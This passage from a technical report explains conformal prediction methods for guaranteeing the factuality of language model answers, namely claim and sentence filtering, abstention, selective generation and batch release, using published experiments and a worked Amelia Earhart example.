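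The table gives the results for the biographies. The AUROC columns show the best method for each kind of unit.

| Model | Claims true | Sentences true | Best AUROC, claims | Best AUROC, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 46.2% | 0.800 | 0.678 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 45.5% | 0.759 | 0.694 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.7% | 34.7% | 0.783 | 0.695 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 53.2% | 0.727 | 0.652 |
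| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.6% | 41.1% | 0.794 | 0.716 |

The answers about science and geography show the same pattern, with 68–74% of claims and 49–58% of sentences true. The two accuracy columns aren't perfectly comparable, because Bouchard and colleagues excluded subjective claims but kept every sentence. Still, most of the gap must come from sentences that mix true and false claims, which Min and colleagues had also found in ChatGPT's biographies.

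False claims seem to cluster within sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies averaged 4.4 sentences and 21.8 claims, or about five claims per sentence. If errors were independent, only about 20% of its sentences would be entirely true, but the grader accepted 46%. Variation in sentence length could explain part of the difference, or the grader could be missing small errors in long sentences.

### Why false sentences are harder to detect

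For every model and both sets of questions, the best method for claims had a higher AUROC than the best method for sentences. This may be because a sentence can combine several claims. The first sentence of the Earhart text contains five, and a new answer supports it fully only if it repeats all five. If several of the ten answers omit her birthplace, support for the sentence falls even if none of them contradicts it. A true sentence with an unusual detail can therefore look as doubtful as a false one. When the method checks the claims separately, "Earhart was American" gets strong support and "born in 1898" gets weak support, which makes the error easier to identify.

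Mixed sentences are also harder to grade. GPT-4o regraded samples of 400 units from four of the models, and its grades matched Gemini's on 89–92% of the claims but only 82–85% of the sentences. Label noise may therefore explain some of the apparent weakness of sentence-level detection.

Claims generally have an advantage over sentences, but question-based checks are an exception. Their best AUROC was higher for sentences in seven of the ten combinations of model and question set. Bouchard and colleagues explain this using an example claim, that the comedian Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, so a model can answer differently each time without being wrong. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. The original sentence lists all her professions, which allows a question with one complete answer. Sentences also had two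 questions each and claims only one, which may have contributed to the difference. Even for sentences, question-based checks were seldom the best choice.

Sentences take much less computation to check than claims. The simplest method needs about 50 comparisons per answer for sentences and 250 for claims, and a language model must first extract the claims. Resampling more than five answers brought almost no further improvement for either unit.

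### Guarantees for sentences

Sentence-level guarantees are easiest to interpret in extractive summarization, where a program copies sentences from a document. The copied sentences are faithful to the document, at least taken singly, so the main risk is leaving out something important. A provider can limit that risk with the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction. People mark the important sentences in 99 calibration documents, and a scorer rates the importance of every sentence. For each document, the provider finds the highest cut-off that would keep at least 80% of the marked sentences. If the provider then uses the tenth-lowest of those 99 cut-offs, the summary of a new document will keep at least 80% of its important sentences with probability at least 90%. This probability applies to the whole summary, even though the program scores and removes individual sentences. The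 guarantee covers only completeness, so it would hold even if the document were full of errors.

For text that a model writes itself, a provider could calibrate on false sentences. It would pick one at random from each calibration answer that contains any, then set the cut-off so that a false sentence picked the same way from a new answer has at most a 10% chance of being shown. This does not guarantee that 90% of the sentences shown are true.

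For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the same guarantee gives very different results for sentences and claims. The estimates here assume that the scores of true and false units follow bell curves of equal width, with the AUROCs in the table. A cut-off that lets through 10% of false sentences keeps only about 26% of true ones. Because more than half of the sentences were false before filtering, about 30% of those the reader sees are still false. A cut-off that lets through 10% of false claims keeps about 46% of true ones, and about 8% of the claims the reader sees are false. Claims do better because false ones are easier to detect and made up a smaller share before filtering.

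Bouchard and colleagues tested a filter that has no guarantee, and only on claims. Discarding the least certain half of the claims in the same biographies raised the share of true claims from 72% to about 90%. Because this filter removes a fixed share of the claims, its error rate has to be measured afterwards. A conformal filter instead removes as much text as needed to meet an error rate chosen in advance.

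Such a cut-off can miss its target by a wide margin when the calibration questions differ from users' questions. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 scoring methods on short answers, with cut-offs set to catch a chosen share of the wrong ones. One method involves asking the model whether its own answer is true. With Llama 3 8B, the share of wrong answers this method caught on trivia questions differed from the target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the calibration questions were also trivia, and by 25.5 points when they were mathematics problems.

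Bouchard and colleagues report more encouraging results for long answers. Cut-offs chosen on biographies worked almost as well on science and geography, and vice versa. But they measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted units that are true with the share of true units that are accepted. On the science and geography answers, accepting everything would give an F1 score of about 0.85 for claims and 0.70 for sentences, and the tuned cut-offs did no better. The test therefore gives little evidence that an error rate promised for one subject would hold for another.

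A sentence filter would delete many true claims even if it detected every error perfectly. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, 72% of claims were true but only 46% of sentences were. If sentences contain similar numbers of claims, deleting every false sentence would also delete about 36% of the true claims. The remaining sentences keep the model's own wording, so the filter doesn't need a merge step, but they may not make sense alone. If a filter deletes the first sentence about Earhart because the birth year is wrong, the answer begins "In 1932 she flew solo across the Atlantic", and the reader has to guess who "she" is.

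## What does accepting or rejecting a whole response guarantee?

A system that filters whole responses never edits the model's text, so no sentence loses the context it depends on. It can show the user several responses with a guarantee that at least one is acceptable, or it can produce a single response and withhold it if it looks doubtful.

### Returning several responses

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) adapts conformal prediction sets to free text. A program that names animals can score every label, but nobody can list every possible text, so the method samples responses from the model one at a time. It adds each response to the set unless the response's estimated quality is too low or its wording overlaps too much with a response already there. It then scores its confidence in the whole set, for example by adding up the quality scores, and stops when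 that score is high enough or when it has drawn 20 samples.

If every sample had an independent 30% chance of being acceptable, seven samples would include an acceptable one 92% of the time. In reality the samples aren't independent and the chance varies between questions, so the thresholds for quality, overlap and stopping have to come from calibration data. The guarantee is

$$P\Big(P\big(\text{the set contains an acceptable response}\mid\text{calibration set}\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

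The inner probability is over new questions, and the outer probability is over random draws of the calibration set. Quach and colleagues set δ to 5%, so their method meets its target in at least 95% of calibration draws. Split conformal prediction guarantees its target only on average over those draws.

To find suitable thresholds, the method tests the hypothesis that a combination's failure rate exceeds ε, and the combination passes if that hypothesis is rejected. With ε at 20% and 100 calibration questions, a combination tested alone passes if it fails on at most 13 questions. Testing many combinations would let some bad ones through by chance. The researchers therefore rank the combinations on separate data, test the most promising first and stop at the first one that doesn't pass, which controls the family-wise error rate.

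The method's average failure rate never exceeded the target in tests on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, news summaries and chest X-ray reports. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced sets less than half the size of those from a rule that always drew the same number of samples, averaged over the targets tested.

Acceptability was defined more loosely, as enough overlap in wording with a human-written summary. For an article about boat debris, the first sample failed. It reported that a section of boat thought to come from the 2011 Japanese tsunami had turned up off Oregon, and that biologists considered the environmental threat small. The 19th sample reported the same facts in slightly different words and passed. Only the last of the eight summaries in the final set counted as acceptable.

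The guarantee is also limited because a set can't contain an answer that the model never produces. If none of the 20 samples is acceptable for 8% of questions, no stopping rule can reach 95% coverage. Quach and colleagues' method then reports that it found no valid thresholds. Two later papers build this limit into the guarantee. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees coverage only when the tolerated error is above a minimum risk level that depends on the model and the number of samples. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls the limit a matchability ceiling and trains a predictor to identify questions whose samples are likely to include a correct answer.

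Even when a set is valid, the user still has to work out which response is good, as with the two birth years for Amelia Earhart. A radiologist choosing between draft reports can at least check each one against the image.

### Answering or abstaining

The alternative is to give one answer or say "I don't know". In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini Pro write a main answer and ten more answers to each question. The model judged how many of the ten agreed with the main answer. The system gives the main answer if this count reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

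For each question, the loss is one if the system answers wrongly and zero if it answers correctly or abstains. Raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never increases the loss. That allows the researchers to use conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction to average losses. They choose the lowest threshold λ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}L_n(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha ,$$

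where *Lₙ*(λ) is the average loss on *n* calibration questions. The added 1/(*n*+1) allows for the possibility that the system will get the new question wrong. With 99 calibration questions and α at 10%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers. If the calibration and new questions are exchangeable, the probability that the system answers a new question wrongly is then at most 10%.

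A small calibration set can make the system abstain on every question. This happened with 10 or 15 calibration questions and a 5% target, because the extra term alone exceeds 5%.

### Error among all questions and error among given answers

The guarantee in Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' paper limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. A user who has just received an answer is more likely to care about the share of given answers that are wrong. The two are related by

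$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{answered})=\frac{P(\text{answered and wrong})}{P(\text{answered})} .$$

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 200 and gets 100 of those wrong. It meets a 10% limit on errors among all questions, but half of its answers are wrong. A user who took "at most 10% wrong" to describe the answers would trust them far too much.

Limiting the error rate among given answers is a stronger guarantee than limiting the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. If at most 10% of given answers are wrong, then at most 10% of all questions get a wrong answer, because the system can't answer more questions than it receives. But if the system abstains often, a 10% limit across all questions doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of given answers are wrong.

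Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report wrong answers and abstentions, from which we can calculate how often the given answers were wrong. The table uses their largest calibration sets, which have 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences (puzzles about when someone could have gone somewhere) and 800 for TriviaQA. They tested the match count, an expected match count that uses the model's probabilities to allow fractional values, and the log-probability of the main answer.

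| Task and target | Score | Wrong, among all questions | Abstained | Wrong, among given answers (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 40.5% | 2.5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 3.8% | 61.4% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 100% | none given |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20% |
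| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 6.2% | 54.4% | 14% |

Every row meets its target. On Temporal Sequences, the expected match count and the log-probability have nearly the same error rate over all questions, but the answers chosen by log-probability are wrong almost twice as often as those chosen by expected match count. On TriviaQA, a 10% target can be met while one in five of the answers given is wrong.

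The match count gave no wrong answers on TriviaQA because it abstained on every question. This implies that requiring all ten extra answers to agree with the main one would still have left more than about 10% of questions with a wrong answer, since agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

The distinction also matters for published error rates that come with no guarantee. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. Error among all questions fell by about two-thirds, mostly because the newer model answered less often. Error among given answers fell only from 76% to 54%.

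*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports a test of prompts that make a model question itself before answering, using 11 models and 817 multiple-choice questions. With one version of the prompt, the models answered 87.6% of the questions. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, that version lowered error among all questions by 4.2 percentage points and error among given answers by 2.9 points.

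### Limiting the error among given answers

The error rate among the answers a system gives is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. If a system gives ten answers and only the most confident one is wrong, its error rate is 10%. If the threshold is then raised until only that answer remains, the error rate is 100%. Conformal risk control, in the form used for abstention, requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises, so it doesn't apply directly to this error rate.

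In *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) instead calculate an upper confidence bound on the error among the calibration answers that pass a threshold. They look for a threshold whose bound is close to the target without exceeding it. If no threshold meets the target, the method returns the lowest bound it can establish, so the provider still knows what it can promise.

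They also replaced exact matching with entailment, which accepts different wordings. In one example, the reference answer for the actor who plays Draco Malfoy was "Thomas Andrew Felton". A system calibrated on exact matches withheld "Tom Felton", while theirs gave it. To reduce human labeling, they had a language-inference model label further answers and included a bound on its mistakes in the guarantee.

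They tested the method on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, aiming for at most 25% of given answers to be wrong, with 98% confidence over the random draw of calibration data. GPT-3.5 answered 73% of the questions, and the much weaker Alpaca-7B answered 32%. The reported error rates are 15.9% and 6.9%, respectively. These may be shares of all questions, although the guarantee concerns only given answers. If so, about 22% of the given answers were wrong for both models, as expected from a method that aims to come just under 25%. Both models meet the target under either reading.

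More recent work has mostly pursued this stronger guarantee. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier abstention methods bound the joint probability that a model answers and is wrong, and aims to bound the conditional probability that it is wrong given that it answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) controls error among accepted answers with a lighter method, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows, so a provider with 50 labelled examples can't rely on it. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) extends Lee and colleagues' approach to programs, using automatically generated tests instead of a reference answer.

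A stronger guarantee can mean accepting few answers or none. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) used the proof checker Lean to help decide which answers to mathematics problems to accept. Its calibrated rule accepted 21% of the answers, and 93% of those were correct. Taking the model's most common answer to every problem was correct 91% of the time, so the rule rejected about four-fifths of the answers for a gain of two percentage points. With the stricter Bonferroni correction, the calibrated rules rejected every answer.

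### Releasing part of a batch

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, consider a provider that has a whole batch of outputs and wants to release the trustworthy ones. Their guarantee limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad outputs among those released. They use part of a labelled dataset to train a predictor of whether an output is good, and keep the rest for calibration. Each new output *j* then gets a p-value:

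$$p_j=\frac{1+\#\{\text{bad calibration outputs with a predicted score at least as high as } j\text{'s}\}}{n+1} .$$

If four of 99 calibration outputs are bad and score at least as high as the new output, the new output's p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. A small p-value means that bad outputs rarely score as high as the new one.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values of the *m* new outputs, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most α*k*/*m*, and releases the *k* outputs with the smallest p-values. With ten outputs and a 10% target, an output whose p-value is 0.05 can be released only if at least four others are released with it. The same X-ray report could therefore be released in one batch and withheld in another.

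Gui and colleagues tested the method on batches of 500 TriviaQA answers with a 5% error target. About three-quarters of LLaMA-2-13B-chat's answers were good, and the method released half of those. OPT-13B, a weaker model, gave good answers only about half the time, and the method released almost nothing. Treating the model's own stated confidence as a probability missed the target and released fewer good answers. The calibrated method worked well with a few hundred labelled examples. *ACS* (2025), an interactive successor tested on the same two models, found more good answers at the same error target, with a particularly large advantage in some tests with only 100 examples.

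The false discovery rate is close to the error rate among released answers when the system regularly releases many outputs from large batches. The two can differ when it seldom releases anything, because a batch with no released answers counts as having no errors. If the system releases nothing from nine batches out of ten and one wrong answer from the tenth, the false discovery rate is 10% although every released answer is wrong.

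### Short answers and long text

For a question with a short answer, the whole response is a natural unit for a guarantee. An answer such as "1897" is either right or wrong, and removing part of it wouldn't help. The user asked for one fact, so a guarantee about the response is a guarantee about that fact.

The correctness tests in these experiments rely on that simplicity. Lee and colleagues accept an answer if it implies the reference answer. "Earhart was born in 1897 in Nebraska" implies that she was born in 1897, so it would pass despite the wrong state. Mohri and Hashimoto instead require the reference to imply the output, so they would reject it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' test for TriviaQA checks whether at least half of the reference answer's words appear in the response, so it also ignores false additions. Their longer responses, on Temporal Sequences, include reasoning, but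 each still leads to one checkable result, such as "1pm to 4pm". Good results on such tasks are weak evidence that these methods would work on a biography with 25 separate facts.

Accepting or rejecting whole responses discards many true claims when the responses are long. In the earlier example of 25-claim responses with 2% of claims false and independent errors, even a perfect detector would have to withhold the 40% of responses that contain an error, discarding about 19 true claims for every false one. Removing individual claims, as Mohri and Hashimoto do, avoids most of that loss if the scorer can find the false claims.

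A provider can release more long responses by relaxing the definition of an acceptable one, but the guarantee then covers less. Quach and colleagues and Gui and colleagues both used a program, CheXbert, to label 14 conditions in each generated X-ray report and in the radiologist's report. Quach and colleagues required all 14 labels to match, while Gui and colleagues required at least 12. Under the looser rule, a guarantee that 99% of released reports are acceptable could hold even if every report were wrong about two conditions.

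A report can match all 14 CheXbert labels and still be false. One report passed Quach and colleagues' test even though it put scarring in the right lung instead of the left, because the labels don't record the side.

Quach and colleagues partly address this by also highlighting reliable sentences within the returned responses. A separate calibrated threshold ensures that, with a chosen probability, all the highlighted sentences are correct. In the report with the misplaced scarring, the system highlighted several accurate sentences but not that finding. But correctness was again judged by word overlap with the radiologist's report, which barely changes when "left" is replaced with "right". On a harder X-ray, no sentence reached the threshold, so the system highlighted nothing.

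## How does removing uncertain claims give a guarantee for the whole answer?

Mohri and Hashimoto showed that a filter that deletes only the doubtful claims can still give a guarantee for the whole response. They did this by adapting split conformal prediction from sets of labels to text.

### From sets of labels to text

The program that names animals succeeds if its set of labels contains the right one. A response succeeds if the reference entails it. To connect the two, Mohri and Hashimoto consider the set of all texts that entail a response *y*:

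$$E(y)=\{\,y' : y' \Rightarrow y\,\}, \qquad y^* \Rightarrow y \iff y^* \in E(y),$$

where the starred *y* is the reference. The response is correct exactly when the reference belongs to this set, so a guarantee that the set contains the reference is also a guarantee that the response is correct.

The set of texts that entail a response grows as the response becomes less specific. Any text that entails "Earhart was born in Atchison, Kansas" also entails "Earhart was born in Kansas", but a text that puts her birth in Topeka entails only the second. An empty response asserts nothing, so every reference entails it. Making a response less specific, which Mohri and Hashimoto call back-off, therefore makes it safer, just as adding labels to its set makes a classifier safer. Nobody has to write out the set, and the reader sees a single text. Their implementation backs off by deleting claims, though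 the theory would also allow vaguer wording.

### The algorithm

The provider first needs *n* calibration prompts that resemble the ones users will send. It then sets the threshold in five steps:

1. The language model answers each prompt, and a splitter turns each answer into claims.
2. A scorer gives every claim a number, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true.
3. Annotators check every claim against the reference.
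4. For each response, the provider records the highest score that any false claim received. A response with no false claims gets the lowest possible value.
5. The provider sorts these *n* values and takes the ⌈(*n*+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q̂.

In symbols, the value that the provider records for response *i* is

$$r_i=\max\{\,s(c) : c \text{ is a claim in response } i \text{ that the reference does not entail}\,\}.$$

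When a user sends a new prompt, the system splits the answer into claims and scores them in the same way, deletes every claim that scores below q̂, and has a language model merge the remaining claims into running text. No annotator takes part at this stage.

Mohri and Hashimoto's general definition of *rᵢ* is the lowest threshold at which the filtered response is correct and stays correct at every stricter threshold. The second condition matters for back-off methods that reword the text, because a stricter threshold could introduce a new error. Deleting claims from a list of true claims can't make it false, so for this method *rᵢ* is the score of the highest-scoring false claim. Annotators can therefore label each claim once instead of checking every possible filtered version. If they worked down from the highest score, they could stop at the first false claim.

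### A worked example

Suppose the highest score given to a false claim is recorded for each of nine calibration responses, and the values are .30, .41, .48, .55, .60, .66, .71, .78 and .93. The provider tolerates errors in 20% of responses, so it sets the threshold at the ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8th smallest value, which is .78.

A user now asks about Amelia Earhart and the model writes the text from the start of this report. The scorer rates its six claims:

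| Claim | Score | Correct? | At a threshold of .78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was an aviator | .98 | Yes | Kept |
| She was American | .97 | Yes | Kept |
| She flew solo across the Atlantic in 1932 | .90 | Yes | Kept |
| She was born on 24 July | .80 | Yes | Kept |
| She was born in Atchison, Kansas | .74 | Yes | Removed |
| She was born in 1898 | .62 | No | Removed |

The merged answer might read: "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on 24 July. In 1932 she flew solo across the Atlantic." Both sentences are true, but the filter has deleted her birthplace, Atchison, along with the wrong birth year. Any threshold between .62 and .74 would have removed the year and kept the birthplace. The provider can't know that because nobody has checked this answer, and the provider has to use the same threshold for every question.

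Other targets give different results with the same nine responses:

| Target | Threshold | Claims removed | All remaining claims true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | .60 | None | No |
| 60% | .66 | 1898 | Yes |
| 70% | .71 | 1898 | Yes |
| 80% | .78 | 1898, Atchison | Yes |
| 90% | .93 | 1898, Atchison, 24 July, solo flight | Yes |

At a 90% target, the only claim left is that Earhart was an American aviator. A 95% target would require the tenth-smallest of nine values, which doesn't exist, so the system would have to return nothing. A provider needs at least 19 calibration responses for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target.

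If the scorer had rated the wrong year at .85 instead of .62, the 80% filter would have kept it, and the answer would have contained a false claim. The guarantee allows this in up to 20% of responses. It doesn't limit how many false claims each of those responses contains, and the false claims that remain are always ones the scorer rated highly.

### The theorem and its proof

Write *F* for the filtered response that the system gives to a new prompt. Mohri and Hashimoto prove that

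$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y^*_{n+1} \Rightarrow F_{\hat q}(X_{n+1})\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The guarantee is the lower bound, which requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, α to be at least 1/(*n*+1), and the strictest threshold to produce a response with no claims. The upper bound also requires that a stricter threshold never turns a correct response into an incorrect one.

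The proof applies the ranking argument from split conformal prediction to each response's highest false-claim score. The new response's highest false-claim score is unknown, but it falls among the lowest *k* = ⌈(*n*+1)(1−α)⌉ of the *n*+1 scores with probability *k*/(*n*+1), which is at least 1−α. When it does, the threshold lies above that score, so the filter deletes all the false claims in the response. The upper bound follows because rounding up adds less than one to (*n*+1)(1−α). In the worked example, *k*/(*n*+1) is 8/10, so the probability is exactly 80%.

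The method ranks whole responses rather than individual claims, so claims within a response can depend on each other in any way. If a wrong birth year leads to a wrong age, both errors belong to one response, which still contributes one score. The earlier Bonferroni correction also allows dependence, but it assumes the worst case, whereas this method uses how errors actually cluster in the calibration data. However, each score takes more annotation, since checking 25 responses with 25 claims each requires 625 judgements and produces only 25 scores.

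The proof assumes that no two responses have the same score, and the filter keeps claims that score exactly at the threshold. If many claims share a few round scores, a false claim could tie with the threshold and survive. Mohri and Hashimoto avoid this by adding a little random noise to the scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, avoid it by keeping only claims that score strictly above the threshold.

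Ties between responses with no false claims can't be removed this way, and they limit when the upper bound is useful. If 75% of a model's responses are already free of errors, a filter with a 50% target removes nothing, and 75% of the responses are still correct, far above the bound. The upper bound is informative only for targets higher than the model's own rate. For those targets, it ensures that the filter doesn't deliver 99% correct responses when the provider asked for 80%, but it doesn't limit how much text the filter removes.

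### What the merge step must not do

Annotators label individual claims, but users read the text produced by merging them. Mohri and Hashimoto extend the guarantee from the claims to the merged text by assuming that the reference entails the text if and only if it entails every claim merged into the text. In practice, this means that merging must neither add nor remove claims.

The lower bound needs only one part of this assumption, that the merger adds no false claims. An added false claim turns a response that the calibration counted as a success into a failure, while dropping a true claim loses information but leaves the text correct. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for merging and instructed it to use only the facts provided.

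The merged answer didn't always contain only the retained claims. One mathematics problem asked for the value of *i*⁵ + *i*⁻²⁵ + *i*⁴⁵, where *i* is the square root of −1. GPT-4 had evaluated the middle term incorrectly, and the filter removed that step. The merger then substituted the two surviving results into the sum, a step that appears in neither the retained claims nor the original answer. The substitution is correct, so it did no harm, but the assumption that merging adds no claims doesn't hold exactly.

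*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) contains a rare measurement of the errors introduced by splitting text into claims and merging them again. Its researchers split text into claims, then used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to merge selected claims into training biographies. The biographies would have been 100% factual if the process had been perfectly faithful, but they were 94.4% factual for text from Mistral and 92.7% for text from Llama 2. In a sample of 20 biographies with errors, merging had introduced the error in five.

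The researchers call such errors relatively rare, which is fair for training data, but a response-level guarantee allows fewer of them. If those percentages are shares of claims and merging caused a quarter of the errors, merging made roughly 1.5% of claims false. If errors are independent, about 17% of answers with 12 retained claims would then contain a new falsehood, while an 80% guarantee allows falsehoods from all sources in at most 20% of answers. A stronger merger would probably do much better, but the calibration can't detect the problem because it doesn't use merged text. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) likewise warns that repairing filtered output with a language model brings back the risk of fabricated claims.

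Mohri and Hashimoto also give a version that doesn't need the assumption. Annotators check the text produced from the highest-scoring claim alone, then the text produced by merging the top two claims, the top three and so on, until one of these texts is false. The guarantee then applies to the merged text itself, but annotators have to check many versions of each response. It takes less work to show users the retained claims next to the merged answer, as Mohri and Hashimoto suggest for a related guarantee, or to show the list of claims without merging them.

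### Why longer responses lose more

The threshold depends on the highest-scoring false claims, and a response with more false claims is more likely to contain one with a very high score. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) accordingly attributes output quality to how well the scorer rates individual claims and how common false claims are.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how many true claims filtering removes. Suppose the scores of false claims are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and true claims tend to score higher, with a proportion *t*⁴ of them falling below any threshold *t*. The scorer then has an AUROC of 0.80, matching the best claim-level result in Bouchard and colleagues' tests. If scores are independent and every response has *k* false claims, removing all the false claims from 80% of responses requires a threshold of 0.8 to the power 1/*k*.

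| False claims per response | Threshold | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .80 | 59% |
| 2 | .89 | 36% |
| 5 | .96 | 16% |
| 10 | .98 | 9% |

If one claim in ten is false, the filter keeps about five of the nine true claims in a ten-claim response and about seven of the 45 in a 50-claim response. Under this model, it would never keep more than about eight true claims on average, however long the original answer was. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, and errors that share a cause may get similar scores, which would weaken the effect. Even so, asking for a longer answer may add much less to the filtered text than to the original.

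Long responses also raise the threshold for short ones. Suppose half of all responses are short, with one false claim each, and half are long, with five. The shared threshold for an 80% target is then about .92. About 92% of the short responses pass but only 68% of the long ones, for an average of 80%. Short responses lose more true claims than they need to, and readers of long responses get less protection than the advertised 80%.

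Relying on the highest false-claim score also makes the threshold sensitive to labelling mistakes. With 25 calibration responses and a 90% target, the threshold is the second-highest of the 25 scores. If an annotator wrongly marks a confidently stated true claim as false, the threshold may rise for every user. Marking a false claim as true can lower the threshold and break the guarantee.

Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in earlier crowdsourced annotations, so they labelled the claims themselves. Automatic labelling can also be unreliable. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 check 100 biographical claims against Wikipedia. The model marked 20 as contradicted, but manual inspection overturned 15 of those verdicts.

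### Scoring the claims

The choice of scorer determines how many true claims the filter deletes. Mohri and Hashimoto compared two simple baselines with two methods they recommend considering in practice.

The first baseline gives each claim a random number. The second, ordinal scoring, uses the claim's position. In a response with 20 claims, the first claim scores 19 and the last scores 0. A threshold of ten therefore removes the last ten claims of every response, or all of them if there are ten or fewer.

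Self-reported confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that GPT-4 is asked to give each claim as it splits the response. The prompt uses 1 for obvious facts, such as that the earth is round, and 0 for very obscure ones, such as the birthdays of little-known people. The scale mixes how sure the model is with how widely known the fact is, so a true but obscure birthday may get a low score.

Frequency scoring samples five more answers to the same prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. GPT-4 then judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it. As with the resampling methods for sentences, a true claim loses support whenever a new answer leaves it out. With only five answers to count, many claims tie, and Mohri and Hashimoto broke these ties using self-reported confidence.

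They also tested an oracle that gives true claims a higher score than false ones. No provider could run it on unchecked answers, but it indicates how much text a perfect scorer would save from removal.

Frequency scoring did best in practice, and later work on long answers supports this. Bouchard and colleagues found that checking claims against resampled answers, with or without a network of claims, worked better than asking the model how confident it was. Meyer and colleagues found the opposite on 99 trivia questions. Self-reported confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5, while agreement with three further answers had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. Three answers allow only four scores, which puts agreement at a disadvantage. Trivia questions also have one short answer each, so the result may not apply to biographies.

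Errors that the models repeated matter more for a guarantee. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three further answers, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. A false claim with unanimous support gets the highest possible score, so frequency scoring alone can remove it only by removing every claim. About 4% of DeepSeek's answers were errors of this kind. If each claim in a 25-claim biography had the same chance of being such an error, and the errors were independent, 64% of biographies would contain at least one. Biographical claims may have a different error rate from trivia answers, but an error that is rare among claims can still be common among whole responses.

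Self-reported confidence can be high even when a claim is wrong. In Meyer and colleagues' biographies, one of the five claims that Wikipedia contradicted had a confidence of at least 0.90. Rewording the confidence question, with the answers held fixed, also moved 4–9% of trivia answers across a cut-off of 0.8. These problems don't invalidate a guarantee, but the provider has to use exactly the same prompt for calibration and for users, and recalibrate if it changes the wording or the model.

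### The experiments with GPT-4

In the winter of 2023–24, Mohri and Hashimoto ran experiments using GPT-4 to write the answers, split them into claims, score the claims and merge the results. The prompts were the first 50 from each of three datasets: requests for biographies from FActScore, search queries from Natural Questions, and mathematics problems from MATH, where the claims are steps in a solution.

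Their labels counted subjective claims as supported, so a statement that Earhart was an inspiring pilot can't make a response fail, and a 90% guarantee doesn't cover whether such opinions are fair. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses the same kind of calibration on 60 questions but treats only supported claims as factual, so even an irrelevant claim can make a response fail.

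Across 1,000 random splits into calibration and test halves, the average share of error-free responses closely followed the target. To measure how much filtering removes, each of the 50 responses was filtered in turn after calibration on the other 49. The table gives approximate results for frequency scoring.

| Dataset | Error-free before filtering | Error-free after filtering | Claims removed |
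|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

The biographies provide the strongest evidence for removing claims. Even a perfect system for accepting or rejecting whole responses would have had to withhold at least 70% of them. With the 80% target, the claim filter removed around half the claims from most biographies and usually left something informative. In a paragraph about the journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date and place of birth and his award nominations but kept the description of his career.

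Other biographies turned out worse. A long paragraph about Zelma Wilson was reduced to "Zelma Wilson was an American architect." For the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, no claims remained, and the merging step produced a suggestion to use a search engine. That response counts as error-free, so empty answers can contribute to a high success rate, a problem that Chen and colleagues, among others, later measured directly.

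The success rates come from the labels on the claims, not from checks of the merged text. They therefore confirm that the filter works as the theorem predicts, but they don't test the assumption about merging.

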